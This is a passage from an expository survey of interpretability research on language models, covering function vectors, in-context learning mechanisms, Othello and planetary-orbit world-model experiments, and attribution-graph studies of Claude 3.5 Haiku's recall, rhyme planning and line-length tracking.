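Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry information about the task. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving a word's opposite. They then shuffled the answers in new prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the unshuffled prompts. If the correct answer became more probable, the head's average output carried information about the task. In GPT-J, they added up the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects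 and called the sum a function vector.

Adding this vector to the model's activations often made it perform the task without any examples. Across six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. These figures cover only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed phrases like 'The word "x" means' with an opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

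The effect drops sharply when researchers add the vector in late layers, which suggests that the vector selects a task and later layers carry it out. For opposites, the prompt specifies the task, but the answer comes from knowledge in the weights, unlike in the Dorvek example.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both roles, but heads that ranked high for one tended to score fairly high for the other, so removing induction heads would also remove some heads that carry function vectors. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while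 sparing the strongest induction heads still hurt accuracy considerably, and the difference between the two effects was greater in larger models.

Much of the conflict with the earlier result comes from the choice of measure. In all but the smallest models, induction heads mattered more for the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, while function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy. Kapl and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models with 3 billion weights. Induction heads still have a distinct use in trained models. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues found in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) that removing induction heads harmed models' ability to recall items in order more than removing random heads did.

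Many function-vector heads began as induction heads. In the Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads become function-vector heads but never the reverse. They suggest that the simpler mechanism helps models learn the more complex one. Testing this would require preventing induction heads from forming during training, because removing them from a finished model can't show whether they helped function-vector heads form.

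### The gradient descent hypothesis

Another proposal is that a model learns from examples in its prompt by gradient descent, the procedure that trained its weights. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how attention could do this for linear regression. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers, x and y, and the model must predict y for a new x. If a linear rule starts with a weight of zero, one step of gradient descent on N examples gives the prediction

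prediction for new x = (η/N) × sum over i of y_i × (x_i × new x)

where η is the size of the step. For the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), with η = 0.4 and a new x of 4, the prediction is 0.2 × (3 × 4 + 6 × 8) = 12, which is correct for the rule y = 3x. An attention head can calculate this by using the new x as the query, the example inputs as keys and the example answers as values. The layer must leave out the exponential step, so that the products themselves serve as weights.

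When von Oswald and colleagues trained one-layer networks of this kind on regression problems, the learned weights matched their construction, which is good evidence about those networks. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues made the much broader claim that GPT models in effect fine-tune themselves on the examples in a prompt. They supported it with a mathematical analogy between attention and gradient descent, and with experiments in which prompting and actual fine-tuning produced similar behaviour.

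Comparing behaviour can rule out a proposed procedure, even though it cannot confirm one. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested whether LLaMA-7B learns from the examples in its prompt by gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but reordering the examples in a prompt changed the model's output. Variants of gradient descent that depend on order were still much less sensitive to it than the model was. Prompting and fine-tuning also favoured different next tokens. Shen and colleagues could not test every part of the network that might contain a small internal learner, so a narrower version of the hypothesis remains possible.

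### Looking for the algorithm inside

In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared models' behaviour with known algorithms and then examined the models' activations. They used hidden Markov models, processes whose visible output depends on an unseen state. For example, a player has two loaded dice, one that shows a six half the time and one that shows a six a tenth of the time, and switches dice with a 10% chance after each roll. If both dice are equally likely at first, the chance of a six is 30%. After a six, the probability that the player used the first die rises to 83%, and the chance of another six rises to 41%. The best predictor keeps updating its estimate of which die is in use.

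Dai and colleagues gave 12 open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, sequences from 75 such processes. The models' predictions generally approached the best possible ones as the sequences got longer. No known algorithm matched the models in every setting, but three kinds remained plausible. Two predict the next symbol from a fixed number of recent ones and learn from the sequence how much each should count. The researchers group these as "soft n-grams". The third, the spectral method, uses counts of single symbols, pairs and triples to maintain an estimate of the hidden state. The researchers proved that a transformer could implement all three, so they had to look inside a model to see which it used.

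They trained probes to read quantities that each algorithm would calculate from the activations of Qwen-3-1.7B. They then ran the model on one sequence while changing its activations to match the quantity from another sequence.

Whether a probe could read a quantity was a poor guide to whether the model used it. A probe could easily read a prediction based only on the latest symbol. Swapping that prediction worked well when the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, but had almost no effect when the symbols were noisy and the state changed slowly. The soft n-gram quantity had the strongest effect across both settings. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, a probe could read the ideal estimate of the hidden state, yet even replacing the whole activation did not redirect the prediction as expected.

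Dai and colleagues conclude that models approximate the ideal method using recent symbols, and that they learn this approximation by something like gradient descent. The first claim has reasonable support for Qwen-3-1.7B on these artificial sequences. However, the soft n-gram quantity they swapped was the algorithm's prediction, not an intermediate step, so the swaps show little about how the model computes it. They also trained a probe to read the weights that the algorithm would learn from the sequence, but this doesn't show that the model uses those weights or obtains them by gradient descent. The experiments cover only small alphabets and linear probes, and they show which layers contain the information but not which heads or neurons produce it.

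Such a search also depends on having the right algorithm on the list. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid the need for a list by testing whether two models share an algorithm without identifying it. They create versions of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether activations differ more between the two models than between versions of the same model. On the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, Pythia models of different sizes scored as similar to one another but mostly different from GPT-2, which agrees with earlier analyses of their circuits. If the test is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one, but they would still have to work out the small model's algorithm.

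## Othello and planetary orbits: does prediction build a model of the world?

A model that predicts rolls of loaded dice only has to track which die is in use. A board game has dozens of such hidden facts, and a solar system also has laws of motion. Researchers have trained small transformers on both, with results that seem to conflict. A network trained on lists of Othello moves learned to represent the board, although the lists don't describe it. A network trained on the positions of planets predicted orbits almost perfectly, but when researchers retrained it to output gravitational forces, the values did not follow Newton's law of gravitation.

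### The hidden board

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, Black may play on the empty square, and both white discs turn black.

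Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Each game was a list of up to 60 tokens, one for each square where a player put a disc. The list did not show which discs changed colour or which squares were neighbours.

On new games, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorising games could not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on unfamiliar games was still 0.02%.

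They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on about 1.7% of squares at the best layer of the trained network, compared with about 25% or more in an untrained one. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares even in the trained network.

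Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by adjusting its activations until the probe classified a chosen square as a different colour. They repeated the adjustment in several layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original colour. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so they compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missing and illegal moves as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

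In another 1,000 cases, the edited board could not arise in any legal game, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The training data could not have included moves for such boards, so this is strong evidence that the network works out moves from the board it represents.

### Mine and yours

The linear probes failed because they were trained to classify discs by the wrong property, colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white.

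A black disc is "mine" when Black is about to move and "yours" when White is. If the network stores "mine" as a positive number and "yours" as a negative one, the number for a disc that stays black changes sign after every move. A weighted sum cannot undo this sign change, but a probe with a hidden layer can recover the disc's color by combining the number with information about whose turn it is.

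This made the board much easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the residual stream at each layer, after which the model made an average of 0.10 errors. When they erased a disc instead, the average was 0.02.

However, the board did not explain everything the network did. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough to predict them. Editing the board still changed the predictions at that stage, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits contribute to the same prediction.

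### Many local rules

The network cannot keep one board and update it after every move, as a person following a game does. If it computes the board after move 20 in layer 6, for example, only layers 7 and 8 can use that result at move 21. A chain of 40 updates would therefore need at least 40 layers, and this network has eight.

In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons found what looks like a large collection of local rules instead. One neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the player who just moved". The rule is reasonable because a move at the end of a row often captures discs along it, but it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the result. The neuron does not apply the rule to any other row.

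Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal. The researchers found accurate detectors for about three-quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements in three layers. Switching off one of these neurons usually reduced the probability of its move only slightly, as expected if many rules overlap. The researchers could not rule out a compact general algorithm operating alongside the rules.

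These findings are compatible with the board edits, because a network can assemble the board using local rules and still use the result, as the edits show it does. One could test for local rules by rotating every move in a game by 180 degrees. Othello's starting position looks the same when rotated this way, so a general procedure should do equally well on both versions, whereas separate rules for separate squares might fail on one of them.

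### Orbits without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose planetary motion because it was possible to predict orbits before anyone knew the law behind them. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of force, which also applies to many other problems:

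F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, a total of 20 billion tokens. They rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, about 2 million kilometres apart. The network's squared error in predicting a planet's next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

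They then fine-tuned the network to output forces, giving it the true values at 1% of the points on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. It predicted the remaining forces poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, they summarised the network's predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples gave five different formulas. In one, force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance.

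One could object that a planet's path hardly reveals its own mass, because light and heavy bodies fall in the same way. In the larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues therefore included two true force values from each test system in the training data. In the experiment on our own solar system, the planet's mass didn't matter because they rescaled the forces in each orbit to a maximum of 1. As a control, they gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

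The control shows that a method that already had the right quantities could do the task. But the five strange formulas do not show that the network applied five laws, because symbolic regression returns its best-scoring formula even when the numbers are mostly noise, and that formula can easily change from one noisy sample to the next.

### The inductive bias test

When many rules fit the same few examples, a learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with a model of Othello should generalise according to the state of the board, so they tested whether it did.

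They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and every list of moves that led to that board received the same label. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, tested it on other lists, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Two scores summarise the results:

- **Respecting state:** how often two lists that lead to the same board get the same prediction.
- **Distinguishing state:** how often two lists that lead to different boards get different predictions.

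Vafa and colleagues rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They also tested a simpler world in which a walker moves along a line of five positions, and "right, right, left" leads to the same place as "right".

| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
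| Pretrained transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Pretrained LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The LSTM did better on the line, perhaps because this older kind of network updates a running state after each token. On Othello, the pretrained transformer's most probable move was legal 99.9% of the time, but pretraining did not improve either of its scores.

The test for orbits, where the state varies continuously, used labels calculated from the masses, relative positions and velocities. It compared the network with a method that was given those quantities directly. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

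The transformer was worse at distinguishing Othello boards that allow exactly the same next moves (a score of 0.46) than boards that allow different ones (0.63). This fits the training objective, which gives a network no direct reason to separate two boards with the same legal moves. Rofin and colleagues found a gap that also fits this objective. Their probes were more accurate on squares that affect the next move than on the rest, and the difference grows in deeper layers.

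### Does fine-tuning reveal what prediction used?

The network's activations may contain the board and other information, such as the order of the moves. With only 100 random labels, fine-tuning can fit the examples using any of this information. A low score therefore shows that the network has not reduced a game to its current position. It doesn't show that the network predicts moves without using the board. The editing experiments are better evidence on that question.

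Some other results from Vafa and colleagues also suggest that pretraining supplied useful information about the board. They fine-tuned networks to report whether there were more black or white discs, which depends entirely on the current position. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. When the task was to report whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, the pretrained transformer scored 96.5% and the other 85.5%. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the networks "don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks", at least if that claim covers every new task.

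Still, the test measures whether a network's internal state helps with tasks other than its original predictions, which probes and edits do not measure. A state that helps only with predicting orbits would be of little use to scientists who want to apply the network to other questions about gravity.

### Kepler's method

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to the representation of coordinates as tokens. Each of the 7,000 values for a coordinate started with an unrelated random vector, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Even after training, the best linear map from these vectors to the true coordinates explained only 86% of their variance. A circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud, a poor basis for calculating distance. However, the network predicted positions so accurately that its later layers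 must have recovered better information in some form. The tokens are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates in a simpler setting, with one planet and a sun of the same mass every time. They added noise to the input positions so that the networks learned to cope with their own errors. They then varied how many earlier positions a network could use:

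| Positions available | Variance in force explained by a linear probe | Variance in the ellipse's measurements explained by a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. Two positions are too few to determine the ellipse from its geometry alone, but they are enough for Newton's method when the time step is short:

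next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Here the acceleration depends only on the planet's current position, because the sun always has the same mass.

The networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately, probably because fitting many points averages out noise. So for these data, training for accurate prediction favours Kepler's method over Newton's. An ellipse is a real regularity of the world, but it would be less useful if another heavy body disturbed the planet.

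Liu and colleagues say that limiting the context makes the network discover Newtonian forces, but their evidence does not fully support this. By the formula above, the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of the two input positions and the next position. A linear probe could therefore find it in a network that stored only the two inputs and an accurate prediction. Liu and colleagues did not edit the network's representation of the force to test whether the predicted orbit changed as Newton's law requires.

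### What counts as a world model

The Othello and orbit researchers also tested for different things. For Vafa and colleagues, a network has learned a world model if it generalises to new tasks according to the state of that world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define the term by what happens inside the network instead. In its simplest form, their definition requires a simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads a simplified state of the world from the activations. They add three conditions to exclude trivial cases:

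- **Learned:** no equally simple function can read the state from the input.
- **Emergent:** no equally simple function can read it from the output.
- **Causal:** the represented state affects the output in a predictable way.

A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly from a complete lookup table would still fail this definition. The conditions also exclude some results that sound impressive, such as finding a map of the world in a language model's activations. Simple statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough map, so finding one doesn't show that the model did anything interesting to produce it.

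The Othello network meets all three conditions for the colours of the discs. The colours are not a weighted sum of the moves, the legal moves do not determine the whole board, and editing a colour changes the predictions as expected. Empty squares do not meet the first condition, because the list of moves already shows which squares have discs.

The definition covers the state of the world but not the rules by which it changes. It also allows a network to combine a world model with unreliable shortcuts. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and describes models trained on Othello as internalising the rules of the game. The evidence for this is weaker, since a neuron that handles captures from A4 but not from A5 does not express a general rule of capture.

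Next-token training can therefore produce an internal representation of the world's state that the network uses, without producing a representation of the general law that governs that world. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, the Othello network has state-of-the-world understanding but has not been shown to have principled understanding.

### Large pretrained models

Neither experiment is direct evidence about large language models, whose training text includes Newton's law and many examples of its use. Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave the models 450 positions from a planet's orbit and the true force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. The masses do not change within an orbit, so the force is a constant divided by r², and one known force is enough to find the constant. Most of the models'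 predictions for the other positions were still poor. The test was small, with only five solar systems. Newton's law was almost certainly in the models' training text, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

Other researchers test whether models keep track of changing facts in ordinary language. In one task, a text describes people moving objects between boxes, and the model must say what each box contains. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which text-only models with up to 175 billion weights failed this task. The 2026 paper reports that models with fewer than a billion weights successfully tracked changes in naturalistic stories, so the artificial format may have contributed to the earlier failures.

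Researchers have also identified a method for tracking entities that takes fewer successive steps than updating after every event. If the contents of box A go into box B, and the contents of B then go into C, a network can combine the two moves into "A to C" without knowing what was in A. By repeatedly combining moves in pairs, it could process eight moves in three rounds. Othello moves are harder to combine because the discs a move captures depend on the rest of the board.

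*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) adopts Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition and applies it to worlds that appear only in the prompt. The prompt lists fruits in the order of a random walk on a hidden map, where each step goes to a neighbouring fruit. It then gives examples of a different task, such as matching "lime" with "fig", the fruit two places to its right. The study reports that these examples lead models to use their representation of the map. A model may therefore represent a world and still fail a new task if the prompt does not make clear how to use that representation.

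## Claude 3.5 Haiku: tracing recall, rhyme and line length in a production model

The researchers who looked for a board inside the Othello network knew from the game's rules what a board is, but nobody knows in advance which intermediate steps a model takes with ordinary text. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for finding these steps without guessing them first. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the commercial model whose two paths for addition we described earlier.

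### Drawing the graph

Since single neurons are hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using features that people can interpret more easily. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and of every later one. Training minimised

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

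where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps most features at zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. To label a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most and check which output tokens it makes more probable.

They then study one prompt at a time:

1. They run the original model and record how much each attention head attends to each position. From here on, these attention patterns stay fixed.
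2. They replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder's features. Wherever the features' output differs from the original, they add an error term to make up the difference, so this corrected copy gives exactly the original output on this prompt.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They prune the graph and group features with similar roles by hand.
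5. They change some of the features' activations in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the third step simple, because contributions then just add up:

input to feature t = sum over s of (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" feature, with an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4, and from a feature for naming capitals, with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5. They contribute 2 and 1.5, so if there are no other inputs, the "Texas" feature accounts for 57% of the total.

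Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

The fifth step is essential because the graph describes the copy, which may work differently from the original. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of an intervention, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. They rely mainly on changes in the model's output, because their method of intervening guarantees some of the effects on other features.

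### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It might also have memorised a direct association between the two cities.

The graph contains two routes to "Austin". On the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features for naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connect directly to features for Austin.

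Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer route by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

The researchers also ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but they had to activate those features more strongly.

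This is good evidence that Texas is an intermediate step, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and a memorised association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced "Sacramento". The swap does not show how much the direct route contributes without intervention, and it covers only one kind of question.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the word "rabbit" back through the graph, they found important parts of the computation at the newline token between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for two candidate last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme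 only when it reached the last word.

The candidate rhyme words also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for making a comparison. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison.

In another test, they suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green" at each position in the text in turn. This changed the final word only at the newline. They then activated "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line makes sense, but the activated feature has overridden the rhyme. One of the published lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which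 suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

The interventions changed both the last word of the line and the words leading up to it, which is much stronger evidence of planning than a probe could provide. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have lacked features for the other words, or the model may not always plan.

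Next-token training can reward planning of this kind. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a forum discussion of the papers, quotes one of the researchers on the answer "An astronomer". To predict "An" instead of "A", a model needs to represent that the next word will start with a vowel. Likewise, "like" is easier to predict for a model that already represents "rabbit" as the likely last word of the line.

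### Planning in open models

Outsiders could not repeat the experiments on Haiku because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for similar planning in 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights, using a simpler method that does not need a transcoder.

To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, the researchers averaged a model's activations at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single token in a new line that rhymed with "sick". They did this for 20 pairs of rhymes and generated 1,000 couplets for each pair.

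When they made the change at the last word of the first line, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one. The exceptions were two of the weakest rhymers.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether models choose the words in the middle of the second line to fit the coming rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the model had written the line to end with an "-ick" rhyme, it should still tend to choose such a word without the first line. All 23 models supplied the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines written after an intervention, they supplied the new rhyme about as often as the original rhyme for ordinary lines.

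The method also worked for answers to questions. If a question suggests the answer "eye" and the intervention at the question mark favours "heart", the model should switch from "an" to "a" before the noun. All the models shifted in this direction. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism" and appears in models with as few as 1 billion weights.

That conclusion depends on a broad definition of planning. Changing the last word of the first line may only change the sound that the model later looks back to when producing the rhyme. An intervention at the newline, where Haiku's candidates appeared, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing the activations of two attention heads with those from the altered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the intervention's effect in four couplets. These heads attended to the end of the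 first line throughout the second, but usually influenced the output only towards the end of the second line. This looks more like checking the required sound a few words before the rhyme than choosing a particular word at the start of the line.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter definition of planning. A model must represent a particular future word or concept, and that representation must cause the model both to produce the word and to prepare a suitable context for it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" would not count just because it later led the model to produce "Austin". It would also have to help produce "is", which the model can predict without knowing the capital.

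They tested Qwen 3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a". Larger models did better on "an", and the 14-billion-weight model got more than 80% of these cases right. Suppressing that model's features for the planned noun made "an" less probable. Where models had chosen wrongly, making those features five times as active raised the probability of "an" considerably, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Strengthening random features did not help. The mid-sized models therefore seem to have the mechanism but often fail to activate it.

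Hanna and Ameisen found features similar to those for "an accountant" when a model had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the answer to a subtraction. This weakens a possible objection that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, because "is 1" is much less plausible as a single word.

They found much less planning in poetry. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half of the 985 couplets they tried, and often represented a rhyme in advance, but seldom used that representation to shape the line well before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues regard the two studies as consistent, which is true if "planning" covers both preparing for a sound and choosing a word. Neither study establishes that open models commonly choose a word at the start of a line and write towards it, as Haiku did with "rabbit".

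### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes.

Part of the problem is that the transcoder imitates the model imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, without error terms to correct it, and tested how often the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original. The best result was 50%, for a small 18-layer research model rather than Haiku. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the small model and 21.7% for Haiku.

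The error terms restore the correct output but are themselves unexplained. In one representative graph, 80% of the inputs to important nodes came from features or prompt tokens, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term. The second figure is lower because one unexplained step breaks the whole path. When a request for malware contained scrambled words, error terms made up nearly all of the graph at those words, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

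The corrected copy can also respond differently from the original model to the same intervention. One layer after an intervention, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew over later layers. Interventions therefore support the broad mechanism a graph describes better than they support its details.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. A graph built with a cross-layer transcoder collapses this chain into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but may hide work that the original model does in stages.

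The most serious omission is that the graph does not explain why attention heads attended where they did, though it includes the information they move between positions. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph attributes the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out how the model matched the second "Aunt" with the first, which is what an induction head does and what we would want explained. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose B because of features at option B, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right answer. The standard interventions also keep attention fixed, so they cannot correct this omission.

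Researchers have since made progress on several of these problems. A later technique attributes a head's attention to pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a way to fine-tune a model so that each head attends to fewer tokens, which simplifies the graphs while keeping performance close to the original. Another replacement for the feed-forward blocks represents operations, such as rotating a vector, as well as the features that go in and come out. Anyone can now build and test graphs for open models with *circuit-tracer*, a free software library that Hanna and Ameisen used for their study. But Barez and colleagues still estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of behaviour.

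### Knowing when a line is full

Much of the text that models learn from, such as code and old emails, has lines of limited width. Predicting where a line will end requires working out how many characters fit, but the model receives tokens without character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) explains much of how Haiku does this. It is one of the fullest accounts of how a commercial model performs an ordinary task, and attention is central to it.

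In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line is 42 characters long after "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs 9 characters including the space before it. Only 8 remain, so the model should start a new line. When the next word should be "tin" instead, it fits on the current line.

#### Counting the characters

Each token's initial vector contains information about the token's length. Attention heads in the first two layers combine these lengths into a count of the characters since the last newline. Each head makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens, assuming about four characters per token, and corrects it if the tokens are longer or shorter than average.

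Suppose a head attends only to the newline for the first four tokens of a line, then gradually shifts its attention away from the newline over the next eight. While it attends only to the newline, it contributes an estimate of about 16 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, the line must have at least 12 tokens, so the head contributes an estimate of about 48 characters. Other heads switch at different points, and the sum of their outputs is more precise than the output of any one head. Five heads in the first layer explain 93% of the variance in the count, and 11 heads across the first two layers explain 97%.

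The model represents the character count along a twisting curve, not as a single number that grows along a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in those averages. Mathematicians call a smooth curve or surface like this a manifold. Ten features divide the curve into overlapping ranges, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, so the same representation can be described as a curve or as a set of features.

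The curve bends through six dimensions, a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable. Keeping 150 counts well separated on a straight line would need a very large range of values, and giving every count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

To check that the model uses this curve, the researchers removed the six dimensions from an early layer. The loss rose sharply when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. When they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, the model changed its prediction about the line break accordingly.

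#### Comparing the count with the width

The model also has to infer the line width. At each newline, it stores the finished line's length on another curve. "Boundary heads" then compare the current count with this length.

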